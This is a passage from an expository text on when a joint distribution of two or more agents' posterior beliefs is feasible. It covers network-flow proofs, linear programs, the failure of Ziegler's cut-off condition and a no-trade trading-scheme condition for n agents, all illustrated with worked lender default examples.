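- The pipes from A_2 to the sink contribute Σ_{y ∈ A_2} y · P_2(y).

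The sum of these is at least p if and only if

Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) ≥ Σ_{x ∈ A_1} x · P_1(x) − Σ_{y ∈ A_2} y · P_2(y).

This is the left-hand inequality of the agreement form, with sums in place of integrals. The pairs of sets correspond one-to-one with the cuts. If all the inequalities hold, every cut has capacity at least p, so the network can carry a flow of p and P is feasible. For the lenders with a prior of 0.3, the cut with A_1 = {0.6} and A_2 = {0.1} has capacity 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.36, which exceeds the required flow of 0.30.

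The short proof of the max-flow min-cut theorem shows how an infeasible distribution leads to a violated inequality. Suppose a largest flow is smaller than p. We first mark each of Ann's posteriors whose pipe from the source is not full. Next, we mark each of Bob's posteriors that has a pipe from a marked posterior of Ann's that is not full. Then we mark each of Ann's posteriors that sends a positive amount to a marked posterior of Bob's. We repeat these last two steps until there is nothing new to mark.

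Every marked posterior of Bob's has a full pipe to the sink. If one of these pipes had room left, we could follow the marks back to the source and increase the flow along this route, adding a little to each pipe the route follows forwards and subtracting the same amount from each pipe it follows backwards. This is impossible because the flow is already as large as it can be.

Let A_1 and A_2 be the sets of Ann's and Bob's marked posteriors. Every pipe that crosses this cut towards the sink is full, since otherwise the marking would have continued or the flow could have grown. Nothing flows back across the cut, because any unmarked posterior of Ann's that sent flow to a marked posterior of Bob's would also be marked. The capacity of the cut therefore equals the size of the flow, which is less than p, so the inequality for A_1 and A_2 fails.

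The table shows a largest flow for the independent posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, again as numbers of companies.

| | Bob at 0.9 | Bob at 0.1 | Defaults placed | Defaults required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at 0.9 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Ann at 0.1 | 5 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Defaults placed | 30 | 5 | 35 | |
| Defaults required | 45 | 5 | | 50 |

Ann's posterior of 0.9 has only 30 of its 45 defaults, so we mark it. The entry where she is at 0.9 and Bob is at 0.1 still has room, so we mark his posterior of 0.1 too. His column already has its 5 defaults, and none of them are in the row where Ann is at 0.1, so the marking stops. The marked sets are {0.9} and {0.1}, the same sets we used to show infeasibility in the previous section. The 15 defaults that cannot be placed correspond to the shortfall of 0.15. In general, the largest shortfall across the inequalities equals the part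 of p that the network cannot carry.

The conditions involve only sets, which is a special feature of this problem. A finite system of linear equations and inequalities has a solution unless some weighted combination of them is contradictory, and in general the weights can be any numbers. This problem can be written as a network because each entry of the table counts towards only two totals, one for each agent. In a network, it is enough to decide which side of the cut each node is on.

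### From finite to continuous distributions

The finite argument does not directly cover posteriors with a continuous distribution, such as a uniform one. Dawid and colleagues relied on a more general theorem, due to Kellerer (1961), in *Funktionen auf Produkträumen mit vorgegebenen Marginal-Funktionen*, and Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. Take any distribution P on pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, any p between 0 and 1, and any two distributions M_1 and M_2 on the interval. There is a probability distribution Q with marginals M_1 and M_2 that never exceeds P/p if and only if, for all measurable B and C,

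P(B × C)/p ≥ M_1(B) + M_2(C) − 1.

The inequality is necessary. Under Q, the first number is in B with probability M_1(B) and the second is in C with probability M_2(C), so both occur with probability at least M_1(B) + M_2(C) − 1. This probability cannot exceed P(B × C)/p. The theorem shows that the inequality is also sufficient for Q to exist, even when there are infinitely many rows and columns.

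The theorem isn't specific to beliefs, and M_1 and M_2 need not be related to P. To apply it to feasibility, let M_i be the marginal P_i reweighted by x/p. Multiplying the inequality by p then gives the sum form, and the theorem's Q is the distribution of beliefs in the high state.

Mathematicians had already solved special cases. Arieli and colleagues mention a 1949 result by Lorentz for a ceiling that is uniform over the square, and the Gale–Ryser theorem, its counterpart for matrices. They also note that one could prove the two-agent theorem with a version of max-flow min-cut for networks with a continuum of edges.

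We can extend the finite case to continuous posteriors by approximation. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals and replace each posterior by that agent's average posterior within its interval. The new distribution has finitely many posteriors. It satisfies the inequalities if P does, because any set of the new posteriors corresponds to a union of intervals with the same probability and the same integral of the posterior. By the flow argument, the new distribution then has a corresponding distribution Q_N of beliefs in the high state.

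These approximations converge to P as N grows, because no posterior moves by more than 1/N. Some subsequence of the distributions Q_N also converges, because the probability distributions on the square form a compact set. Arieli and colleagues rewrite the two required properties as statements about averages of continuous functions. Such statements remain true in the limit, so the limit Q has both properties and P is feasible.

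This approximation uses the inequalities only for finite unions of intervals, so it is enough to check them for those sets rather than for all measurable sets, as Burdzy and Pitman note.

### The probability of the high state given both beliefs

Dividing pQ by P gives a function φ(x, y), the probability that the state is high given that Ann's posterior is x and Bob's is y. In terms of φ, the distribution P is feasible if and only if some measurable function φ with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

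E[φ(x_1, x_2) | x_1] = x_1 and E[φ(x_1, x_2) | x_2] = x_2.

In terms of φ, the upper bound on Q means that φ must be at most 1. The conditions on the marginals mean that φ must average to x over all the cases in which an agent's posterior is x.

For the lenders with a prior of 0.3, φ(0.6, 0.6) is 20/24, or about 0.83. φ is 4/16 = 0.25 when only one of them sees a warning, and 2/44, or about 0.05, when neither does. Ann's posterior is 0.6 for 40 companies, and Bob's is also 0.6 for 24 of them. The average of φ over those 40 companies is (24 × 20/24 + 16 × 0.25)/40 = 0.6, which equals Ann's posterior.

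This φ is the formula Dawid and colleagues sought for combining two experts' probabilities. They call φ and P *compatible* if the two equations hold. A given P may have no compatible φ, exactly one, or many.

The lenders' distribution allows many choices of φ. Suppose d of the 24 companies that trigger a warning for both lenders go on to default. Calibration then requires 24 − d defaults in each of the two mixed entries and d − 18 in the last. None of these numbers can be negative, so d can be anything from 18 to 24, and φ(0.6, 0.6) can be anything from 0.75 to 1. Someone who knows P and hears 0.6 from both lenders should therefore put the probability of default at 0.75 or more.

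An explicit formula for φ can prove feasibility without using the inequalities. If the posteriors are independent, Dawid and colleagues' formula φ(x, y) = x + y − p satisfies both equations. For example, given Ann's posterior x, Bob's still averages to p, so φ averages to x + p − p = x. The formula therefore proves feasibility if its values always lie between 0 and 1. If each posterior is either 0.3 or 0.7 and p = 1/2, the values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the distribution is feasible. If each is either 0.1 or 0.9, the values include −0.3 and 1.3, so the formula fails. The violated inequality is still needed to prove infeasibility, because it rules out every φ, while the failure of this formula leaves open that another might work.

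The condition also implies that the same distributions are feasible when the agents estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 instead of the probability of an event. Suppose Ann and Bob estimate Z, the fraction of a company's debt that it will fail to repay, and their expectations of Z are x_1 and x_2. The average of Z given both expectations is then a function φ(x_1, x_2) that satisfies the two equations. Conversely, for any such φ, we can define an event by drawing the pair (x_1, x_2) and then making the state high with probability φ(x_1, x_2). Burdzy and Pitman use this argument to prove the equivalence.

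If a feasible P has a density, some compatible φ takes only the values 0 and 1. Dawid and colleagues derived this from the work of Gutmann and colleagues, who proved that for any density with values between 0 and 1, there is another with the same marginals that takes only the values 0 and 1. Two agents can therefore both be uncertain while their posteriors together determine the state. At each pair of posteriors, either all of the companies default or none do, rather than a fraction φ between 0 and 1, in a pattern that keeps both agents calibrated. Without a density, such a φ may not exist. If both posteriors are always 0.3, for instance, φ must be 0.3 at that single pair.

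### What equality implies about the state

When one of the inequalities holds with equality, an analyst who sees only P can infer the state for some pairs of posteriors. In any information structure that produces P, the difference between the two integrals is

Pr(high, x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) − Pr(high, x_1 ∉ A_1 and x_2 ∈ A_2),

because the cases in which both posteriors are in their sets cancel. Subtracting this from the left side of the inequality, Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2), leaves the slack:

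slack = Pr(low, x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) + Pr(high, x_1 ∉ A_1 and x_2 ∈ A_2).

If the slack is zero, both of these probabilities are zero. Then, in every information structure that produces P, the state is almost surely high when x_1 is in A_1 and x_2 is outside A_2, and almost surely low when x_1 is outside A_1 and x_2 is in A_2.

In the previous section's example, Ann's posterior is 1/5 for one group of 50 companies and Bob's is 2/5 for another group of 50, and the two groups can share at most 40 companies. If they share exactly 40, the right-hand inequality holds with equality, so the division of defaults in that example is the only one possible.

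A positive slack is also informative, because P determines its size. For the lenders with a prior of 0.3, the sets {0.6} and {0.1} give a slack of 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06. So the companies that don't default when both lenders see a warning and those that default when neither does must total 6. The original table has 4 of the first kind and 2 of the second. At most 6 of the 24 companies with two warnings can avoid default, so φ(0.6, 0.6) is at least 18/24 = 0.75.

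Equality can determine φ completely. Suppose that the two posteriors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and take A_1 = [a, 1] and A_2 = [0, 1 − a]. The left side of the inequality is (1 − a) · a, and the right side is (1 − a²)/2 − (1 − a)²/2, which also equals a(1 − a). Equality holds for every a, so the state must be high whenever x_1 ≥ a and x_2 > 1 − a, and low whenever x_1 < a and x_2 ≤ 1 − a. Since this is true for every a, the state is high whenever x_1 + x_2 > 1 and low whenever x_1 + x_2 < 1.

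So φ must equal 1 when x_1 + x_2 > 1 and 0 when x_1 + x_2 < 1. This function satisfies the two equations because, if Ann's posterior is x, Bob's exceeds 1 − x with probability x. Arieli and colleagues used the cases of equality in this way to find an information structure for the uniform distribution, which Gutmann and colleagues had already shown to be feasible.

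## How can a given two-agent distribution be tested, and its signals constructed?

If each agent has finitely many possible posteriors, we can test a joint distribution by checking the inequality for every pair of sets. We can also look for an information structure directly by solving a *linear program*, a system of linear equations and inequalities that standard software handles.

### Checking sets or solving equations

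An agent's m possible posteriors form 2^m sets, so two agents with m and k posteriors have 2^(m+k) pairs of sets. That is about a million pairs if each agent has ten posteriors, and more than 10^18 if each has thirty.

A shortcut removes one agent's sets from the search. Fix a set A_1 of Ann's posteriors. Calibration requires the companies in these rows to include a certain number of defaults. The column for Bob's posterior y can hold at most P(A_1 × {y}) of them, because it shares no more companies than that with these rows. It also can't hold more than y · P_2(y), the defaults that Bob's posterior allows in the whole column. So P is feasible if and only if its two means are equal and, for every A_1,

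Σ_y min{P(A_1 × {y}), y · P_2(y)} ≥ Σ_{x ∈ A_1} x · P_1(x).

For each y, taking the minimum is equivalent to choosing optimally whether to include y in A_2. This leaves 2^m checks, still about a billion for thirty posteriors.

The linear program avoids the exponential growth. Its unknowns are the entries f(x, y) of the table in the flow problem, with the same upper bounds P(x, y) and the same row and column totals. If each agent has thirty possible posteriors, there are at most 900 unknowns and 60 equations. A solution also provides the signals, which are pairs of numbers drawn from f/p in the high state and from (P − f)/(1 − p) in the low state. If there is no solution, a maximum-flow algorithm run on the corresponding network finds a pair of sets that violates the inequality.

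Ziegler (2020), in *Adversarial Bilateral Information Design*, uses a program of this kind to choose P as well. Someone who supplies information to two clients can use it to find the feasible distribution that maximizes her expected payoff, since that payoff is linear in the probabilities. Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, give the equations for any finite number of agents and states. They also cover the case where an analyst knows which combinations of posteriors can occur but not how often, so the frequencies become further unknowns. Arieli and colleagues warn that the program can quickly become very complicated, and it is no longer finite if there are infinitely many posteriors.

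### Two posteriors for each agent

One family of distributions is simple enough to solve by hand. The prior is 1/2, each agent's posterior is either r or 1 − r, with r above 1/2, and the two posteriors agree with probability c. The martingale condition makes r and 1 − r equally likely for each agent, so c determines the whole distribution:

| | Bob at r | Bob at 1 − r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at r | c/2 | (1 − c)/2 | 1/2 |
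| Ann at 1 − r | (1 − c)/2 | c/2 | 1/2 |

There are sixteen pairs of sets. In twelve of them at least one set is empty or contains both posteriors, and the inequality then holds automatically. In the other four, each set contains a single posterior. If it is the same posterior for both agents, the right side of the inequality is zero. If Ann's set is {1 − r} and Bob's is {r}, the right side is negative. The only pair that imposes a restriction is {r} for Ann and {1 − r} for Bob, which gives

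c/2 ≥ r/2 − (1 − r)/2, or c ≥ 2r − 1.

So the distribution is feasible exactly when c is at least 2r − 1. Two agents whose posteriors are always 0.9 or 0.1 must agree at least 80 per cent of the time, but 20 per cent is enough if the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4. Independent posteriors agree half the time (c = 1/2), which is enough for the earlier example with 0.7 and 0.3 but not for the one with 0.9 and 0.1.

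The linear program leads to the same condition. Let t be the probability that both posteriors are r and the state is high. The row and column totals then determine the other three entries of f:

| | Bob at r | Bob at 1 − r | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at r | t | r/2 − t | r/2 |
| Ann at 1 − r | r/2 − t | t − r + 1/2 | (1 − r)/2 |

Each entry must lie between zero and the corresponding entry of P. After we drop the bounds that follow from others, this means

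max{r − 1/2, (r + c − 1)/2} ≤ t ≤ min{c/2, r/2}.

Since r and c are at most 1, this range is empty only when r − 1/2 exceeds c/2. A solution therefore exists exactly when c ≥ 2r − 1.

When r = 3/4 and c = 1/2, both limits on t equal 1/4, so there is only one solution. The state is high whenever both posteriors are 3/4, low whenever both are 1/4, and equally likely to be high or low when the posteriors differ. Three fair coins produce this distribution if Ann sees the first coin, Bob sees the second, and the state is high exactly when at least two coins land heads. An agent who sees a head has a posterior of 3/4, because the state is then low only if the other two coins both land tails.

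Agents can also disagree more often than they agree. When r = 2/3 and c = 1/3, an agent with the high posterior gives probability 2/3 to the other's having the low one. This is so even though she thinks the state is probably high, and in the high state the other agent's posterior is usually 2/3. Again there is only one solution, t = 1/6. Suppose there are 60 companies. Ann's posterior is 2/3 for 30 of them, and 20 of those default. Bob's posterior is also 2/3 for 10 of these 20 defaults, but it is 1/3 for all 10 companies in Ann's group that do not default. He therefore shares her high posterior for only 10 of the 30.

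The family can also rule out some continuous distributions. Suppose each agent learns only whether her posterior would have been above or below 1/2, and updates on that. The new distribution has two posteriors for each agent, and it is feasible if the original was. Arieli and colleagues consider a distribution that is uniform over the unit square with two corners removed, one where both posteriors are below 0.1 and one where both are above 0.9. The reduced version has r = 36.55/49 ≈ 0.746 and c = 48/98 ≈ 0.490. Since 2r − 1 is about 0.492, the agents agree slightly too rarely, so the original distribution is infeasible. For the uniform distribution over the whole square, the reduced version has r = 3/4 and c = 1/2, exactly at the limit, so removing even smaller corners of this kind would make it infeasible.

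### Different information behind the same beliefs

Away from the limit, the program can have many solutions. When r = 2/3 and c = 1/2, t can take any value from 1/6 to 1/4. The table shows three of these solutions for 120 companies, with 30 at each pair of posteriors.

| Defaults among the 30 companies with | t = 1/6 | t = 5/24 | t = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 2/3 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Only Ann at 2/3 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
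| Only Bob at 2/3 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Both at 1/3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In every column, 40 of the 60 companies for which Ann's posterior is 2/3 go on to default, and the same is true for Bob's. But the columns differ in what the two posteriors together reveal about default. In the first column, default is equally likely whether one posterior is high or both are, and it never happens when both are low. In the last column, default is certain when both are high, and equally likely whether one is high or neither is. An analyst who sees only P can't tell which of these information structures produced it.

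Someone who knows P but not the information structure may learn nothing about the state from hearing both agents' posteriors. In an example from Herings and colleagues, the prior is 1/3 and each agent's posterior is either 1/2 or 1/4. Of 60 companies, 10 have both posteriors at 1/2, 10 have only Ann's at 1/2, 10 have only Bob's at 1/2, and the remaining 30 have both at 1/4. Let d be the number of defaults among the first 10. Calibration then requires 10 − d defaults in each of the two groups where the posteriors differ and d in the last group, so d can be anything from 0 to 10. If d = 10, a company for which both agents report 1/2 is certain to default. If d = 0, such a company is certain not to default, and the companies that do are exactly those on which the agents differ.

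The solutions also differ in what the agents know about each other. If d = 10 and Ann's posterior is 1/2, she knows that the company will default if and only if Bob's posterior is also 1/2. For any d strictly between 0 and 10, she can't rule out any combination of the state and Bob's posterior. For a given P, the solutions of the linear system form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces such as an interval or a polygon. Herings and colleagues rank information structures by the combinations that agents can rule out, and prove that the least informative structures are those in the polytope's interior. Here the interior contains every structure except d = 0 and d = 10.

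### Why cut-offs are not enough

A tempting economy is to check only sets defined by a cut-off, meaning all posteriors up to some number or all those above it. With thirty posteriors each, there are then only about 900 pairs of cut-offs to try. For two states, this is what Ziegler's condition does. Let F(a, b) be the probability that x_1 ≤ a and x_2 ≤ b. Let H_i(a) and L_i(a) be the probabilities that x_i ≤ a and the state is high or low respectively. The marginals determine these by calibration. For all cut-offs a and b, a feasible distribution must satisfy

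L_1(a) + L_2(b) − (1 − p) ≤ F(a, b) ≤ min{H_1(a) + L_2(b), L_1(a) + H_2(b)}.

The upper bounds hold because the high-state part of the event can't exceed either agent's H, and the low-state part can't exceed either agent's L. The lower bound is the sum form of the two-agent condition, applied to the low state.

These bounds are usually tighter than the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how strongly any two random variables with given marginals can depend on each other. When each agent's posterior is either r or 1 − r, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds allow the agents never to agree, while Ziegler's lower bound implies that they agree with probability c ≥ 2r − 1.

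Ziegler's condition is sufficient when there are two states and each agent has at most two posteriors, because a cut-off can then separate any set of posteriors from its complement. In his main example, which is of this kind, a research organisation runs trials for two competing drug companies that share a prior of 1/3 that the drug works. A company is sure to continue development, whatever it thinks its rival has learned, only if its posterior is at least 2/3. The organisation wants development to continue, and it likes having exactly one company continue at least as much as an even chance of both or neither. If it could ignore feasibility, it would give one company a posterior of 2/3 and the other a posterior of 0, with each company equally likely to get the 2/3. But the lower bound requires both posteriors to be 0 with probability at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. The best feasible distribution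 meets this bound. If the drug works, both companies get a posterior of 2/3. If it doesn't, half the time both get 0, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, gets 2/3 and the other gets 0.

With more posteriors, cut-offs can miss an infeasible distribution. Arieli and colleagues give an example with four pairs of posteriors, shown here for 800 companies:

| Posteriors (Ann, Bob) | (9/40, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/2) | (19/40, 0) | (19/40, 1) |
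|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 360 | 400 | 20 | 20 |

Ann's and Bob's posteriors each average 1/2. Ann's posterior is 9/40 or 3/4 exactly when Bob's is 1/2, which happens for 760 companies. Among those companies, her posteriors imply 81 + 300 = 381 defaults, while his implies 380. The sets {9/40, 3/4} and {1/2} therefore violate the inequality by 1/800.

We can use the shortcut to show that no cut-offs reveal this. For each set of Ann's posteriors, we compare the defaults that the set requires with the most that Bob's columns can hold.

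| Ann's posteriors in the set | Defaults required | Most that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 9/40 | 81 | 360 |
| 19/40 | 19 | 20 |
| 3/4 | 300 | 380 |
| 9/40 and 19/40 | 100 | 380 |
| 19/40 and 3/4 | 319 | 400 |
| 9/40 and 3/4 | 381 | 380 |

Only the last set fails, and no cut-off produces it because it omits the middle posterior. So the distribution satisfies Ziegler's condition but is infeasible. An early version of his paper claimed the condition was always sufficient. He corrected this after Omer Tamuz, one of Arieli's co-authors, pointed out the error.

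Intervals with two end points do better in this example. Bob is certain of default for 20 companies, all of them among the 40 for which Ann's posterior is 19/40. But her posterior implies only 19 defaults among those 40. The single-point intervals {19/40} and {1} therefore violate the inequality when we swap the agents' roles.

Other infeasible distributions pass even a test of all intervals. Suppose that for 40 of 80 companies Ann's posterior is 0.2 or 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3 or 0.6, while for the other 40 hers is 0.4 or 0.8 and his is 0.4 or 0.7. Within each group, the four possible pairs are equally common. In the first group, Ann's posteriors imply 16 defaults and Bob's imply 18, so the distribution is infeasible. Applying the shortcut to all sixteen sets of Ann's posteriors shows that the inequalities fail only for the sets that define the two groups. Each of these sets omits a posterior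 that lies between its members, so the interval test never checks that set.

### When the two beliefs together reveal the state

t can vary because adding one default to each entry where the agents agree, and removing one from each entry where they differ, leaves every row and column total unchanged. The same exchange works for any four entries at the corners of a rectangle, and along longer closed loops that alternate between rows and columns, provided each entry contains both companies that default and companies that do not. If we repeat the exchange around a loop until some entry has only defaults or none, that entry's pair of posteriors reveals the state. We can do this until no such loops remain, and then at most m + k − 1 pairs of posteriors still leave the state uncertain. With thirty posteriors for each agent, that is at most 59 of the 900 pairs.

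If P has a density, it can be produced by signals for which the pair of posteriors almost surely reveals the state. Dawid and colleagues had deduced this from the work of Gutmann and colleagues, and the exchange helps explain it. Any set of uncertain pairs with positive probability contains small patches at the four corners of some rectangle, so a further exchange is possible. A compactness argument shows that some solution allows no further exchange, so uncertain pairs have probability zero in that solution. Neither posterior reveals the state alone, because under a density each agent's posterior is strictly between 0 and 1 with probability one. An analyst who knows only such a P therefore can't rule out that the agents would have learned the state by telling each other their posteriors.

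For the uniform distribution over the square, the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 separates the two states. If each agent learns only which half of the interval her posterior is in, the state is uncertain when one posterior is in the upper half and the other is in the lower half, because the line cuts through both of those quarters of the square. The resulting distribution has r = 3/4 and c = 1/2, and no information structure that produces it lets the two posteriors always reveal the state.

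## What must hold for three or more agents?

When a third lender, Carol, assesses the same companies, each combination of posteriors counts towards three calibration totals instead of two. The max-flow argument no longer works, because each pipe in the earlier network connects only two totals. Arieli and colleagues found a condition for any number of agents by imagining someone who trades with the agents.

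### Trading with each agent at her own belief

A good is worth 1 if the state is high and 0 if it is low. For the lenders, this could be a contract that pays 1 if the company defaults. An imagined mediator sees everyone's posterior and can buy the good from any agent or sell it to her at a price equal to that agent's posterior.

Each agent breaks even on average. In the example with a prior of 0.3, Ann's posterior is 0.6 for 40 companies, and 24 of them default. If the mediator sells her a contract on each of the 40 for 0.6, she pays 24 and gets 24 back. She learns nothing new from the offer, because the mediator bases it only on her own posterior. The mediator's profit equals the agents' total loss, so the mediator must also break even on average. If some trading rule would guarantee the mediator a profit under a joint distribution P, then no information structure can produce P.

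This gives a second proof that the uniform distribution on the square without the corners where both posteriors are below 0.1 or both above 0.9 is infeasible. Arieli and colleagues have the mediator buy one unit from Bob whenever his posterior is below 1/2 and sell one unit to Ann whenever hers is above 1/2.

- Ann's posterior is above 0.9 with probability 9/98 and between 0.5 and 0.9 with probability 40/98. She pays an average of (9 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.7)/98 = 36.55/98.
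- By the same calculation, Bob receives (9 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.3)/98 = 12.45/98.
- With probability 24/98, both posteriors are above 1/2. The mediator then sells to Ann without buying from Bob, and must supply a unit from stock. That unit is worth at most 1.

In the remaining cases, the mediator passes Bob's unit on to Ann, keeps a unit that is worth at least 0, or does not trade. The expected profit is therefore at least

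(36.55 − 12.45 − 24)/98 = 0.1/98 ≈ 0.001.

This is positive, so the distribution is infeasible. We can calculate it without knowing which posteriors go with which state, because we value every unit supplied from stock at 1 and every unit kept at 0.

In the infeasible example with 800 companies from the previous section, the mediator can earn 1 in total by buying from Bob at 1/2 and selling to Ann at 9/40 and 3/4, but not at 19/40. He never needs any stock.

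### The no-trade theorem

Economists had already used common knowledge to explain why differences in information need not lead to trade. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers traders who receive private information after reaching a Pareto-optimal allocation, in which no trade could benefit one trader without harming another. The traders are not risk-seeking, and they agree on how likely each piece of information is in each state. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to accept it, then nobody expects to gain from it. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

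Suppose someone did expect to gain. Before receiving any information, the traders could have agreed to make this trade if and only if the self-evident event on which they all accept it occurred. That agreement would have made someone better off without harming anyone, but no such improvement on the original allocation was possible.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the role of common knowledge with a one-dollar bet. In the version here, Ann wins if the state is high and Bob wins if it is low. There are five cases, with these frequencies out of 100:

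| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State high | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| State low | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ann cannot tell case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4. Bob cannot tell case 2 from case 3, or case 4 from case 5. In case 3, Ann's posterior is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so both expect to win and would accept the bet if they thought no further.

But each should consider when the other would accept. Bob refuses in case 1, where he knows the state is probably high. If Ann knows the case is 1 or 2, she can therefore infer that Bob will accept only in case 2, where she would probably lose, so she refuses. For similar reasons, she refuses in case 5, and Bob refuses when he knows the case is 4 or 5. That leaves only case 3, where the bet is fair, so neither expects to gain.

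The mediator cannot profit from this disagreement either. In case 3, he could buy from Bob at 1/3 and sell to Ann at 2/3, for a sure gain of 1/3. But Ann's posterior is also 2/3 in case 4, and Bob's is also 1/3 in case 2. If the mediator trades with each agent whenever that agent has this posterior, his losses in cases 2 and 4 cancel his gain in case 3. If he traded with Ann only in case 3, his offer would reveal the case to her, and she would no longer pay 2/3. This is why the amount he trades with each agent may depend only on that agent's posterior.

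The no-trade theorem has a converse. If risk-neutral agents hold beliefs about the state and each other's signals that no common prior could have produced, then there are bets that all of them will accept and at least one strictly prefers. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, traces this converse to his 1991 thesis and to an argument implicit in 1990 work by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle. Yossi Feinberg later discovered it independently, and Dov Samet gave a geometric proof. The converse suggests that P might be feasible whenever the mediator cannot profit, but it starts from each agent's full beliefs, and the analyst sees only P.

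### The condition for n agents

A *trading scheme* gives a number a_i(x_i) between −1 and 1 for each agent i and each posterior x_i. This is the amount of the good that the mediator sells to agent i at a price of x_i per unit. If it is negative, the mediator buys that amount instead. Arieli and colleagues proved that a joint distribution P of n posteriors is feasible for some prior if and only if every trading scheme satisfies

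∫ [ Σ_i a_i(x_i) · x_i − max{0, Σ_i a_i(x_i)} ] dP ≤ 0.

The first sum in the brackets is the money the mediator takes in minus what he pays out. The second sum, Σ_i a_i(x_i), is the amount sold minus the amount bought. If this is positive, the mediator must supply that amount from stock, at a cost of at most 1 per unit. If it is negative, he is left with a surplus worth at least 0. The integral is therefore the smallest expected profit he could make from the scheme if he knew only P. We call a scheme *profitable* if this minimum is positive.

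The limits of −1 and 1 only fix the scale, because doubling every trade doubles the guaranteed profit. If the mediator always sells one unit to Ann and buys one from Bob, he needs no stock and earns Ann's average posterior minus Bob's. He could also trade in the opposite direction, so the condition requires the two averages to be equal, and their common value is the prior.

With two agents, suppose the mediator sells one unit to Ann when her posterior x_1 is in A_1 and buys one from Bob when his posterior x_2 is in A_2. The mediator must supply a unit from stock when x_1 is in A_1 and x_2 is outside A_2, so the condition becomes the inequality in the quantitative agreement theorem.

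To prove that the condition is necessary, let θ be 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state. The mediator's actual profit is

Σ_i a_i(x_i) · (x_i − θ) = Σ_i a_i(x_i) · x_i − θ · Σ_i a_i(x_i).

By the calibration identity, θ has average x_i given agent i's posterior x_i, so each term on the left averages to zero, and so does the total. Since θ is 0 or 1, θ · Σ_i a_i(x_i) is at most max{0, Σ_i a_i(x_i)}. The expression in the condition is therefore at most the actual profit, so its average cannot be positive.

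A similar condition appears in auction theory. *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (2023) connects the inequalities in Border's theorem to a no-trade condition in which the agents bet on events that cannot occur together.

### Why the condition is sufficient

Suppose there are finitely many combinations of posteriors x = (x_1, …, x_n). As with two agents, P is feasible if we can find numbers f(x) between 0 and P(x) such that, for each agent i and each posterior y, the values f(x) over all combinations with x_i = y add up to y · P_i(y).

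If these requirements have no solution, some weighted combination of them is contradictory. This general fact about linear systems is called Farkas' lemma. Let a_i(y) be the weight on the equation for agent i's posterior y. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them all up gives

Σ_x f(x) · Σ_i a_i(x_i) = Σ_x P(x) · Σ_i a_i(x_i) · x_i.

Each f(x) is between 0 and P(x), so the left side is at most Σ_x P(x) · max{0, Σ_i a_i(x_i)}. If the right side is larger than this, the requirements contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, every infeasible P has weights that produce such a contradiction. Scaled to lie between −1 and 1, these weights form a profitable trading scheme. So if there is no profitable scheme, the numbers f(x) exist, and we can use them to construct signals that produce P, as we did for two agents.

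Linear programming software can find either signals that produce P or a trading scheme that proves P infeasible. The difficulty is that the program has one unknown for each combination of posteriors that occurs, and five agents with thirty posteriors each can have 24.3 million combinations.

Morris derives the same condition for finite distributions from the no-trade theorem and the minmax theorem for zero-sum games. One player chooses φ(x), the probability that the state is high given all the posteriors, and the other chooses a trading scheme. P is feasible if a single φ prevents every scheme from making an expected profit. The condition on P requires only that for each scheme some φ prevents a profit, namely the φ that makes the good worth 1 when the mediator has to supply it from stock and 0 when he has a surplus. By the minmax theorem, the two requirements are equivalent. The proof extends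 to more than two states.

For continuous distributions, Arieli and colleagues use a theorem from Hansel and Troallic's *Sur le problème des marges* (1986). Suppose we want a measure that gives each event a probability between a lower and an upper bound. Take any two finite lists of events such that every outcome belongs to at least as many events in the second list as in the first. The lower bounds on the first list must then add up to no more than the upper bounds on the second. The theorem states that if this holds for all such pairs, a finitely additive measure within the bounds exists.

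In our problem, the measure is Q, the distribution of the posteriors in the high state. Calibration fixes Q on events that involve only one agent's posterior, and P/p bounds it above on all other events. This bound also makes Q countably additive, as a probability distribution must be. The same event can appear several times in a list, much as the mediator can trade different amounts at different posteriors.

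### Three beliefs that fit in pairs but not together

Checking each pair of agents separately is not enough to show that a joint distribution for three agents is possible. Arieli and colleagues give a counterexample in which three agents have independent posteriors, each taking the values 3/14, 1/2 and 11/14 with probability 1/3 each.

Any two of these agents have a feasible joint distribution. Take 126 companies, with 14 for each pair of posteriors. The following numbers of defaults are one solution:

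| | Bob at 3/14 | Bob at 1/2 | Bob at 11/14 | Defaults required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at 3/14 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Ann at 1/2 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| Ann at 11/14 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 33 |
| Defaults required | 9 | 21 | 33 | 63 |

But the joint distribution of all three posteriors is infeasible. Suppose the mediator buys one unit from every agent whose posterior is 3/14, sells one to every agent whose posterior is 11/14, and doesn't trade with those at 1/2. On average, he earns (11/14 − 3/14)/3 = 4/21 from each agent, or 4/7 in total.

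He needs stock only when more agents are at 11/14 than at 3/14. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, one requires three units, three require two, and six require one. The average requirement is (3 + 6 + 6)/27 = 5/9, so his expected profit is at least

4/7 − 5/9 = 1/63.

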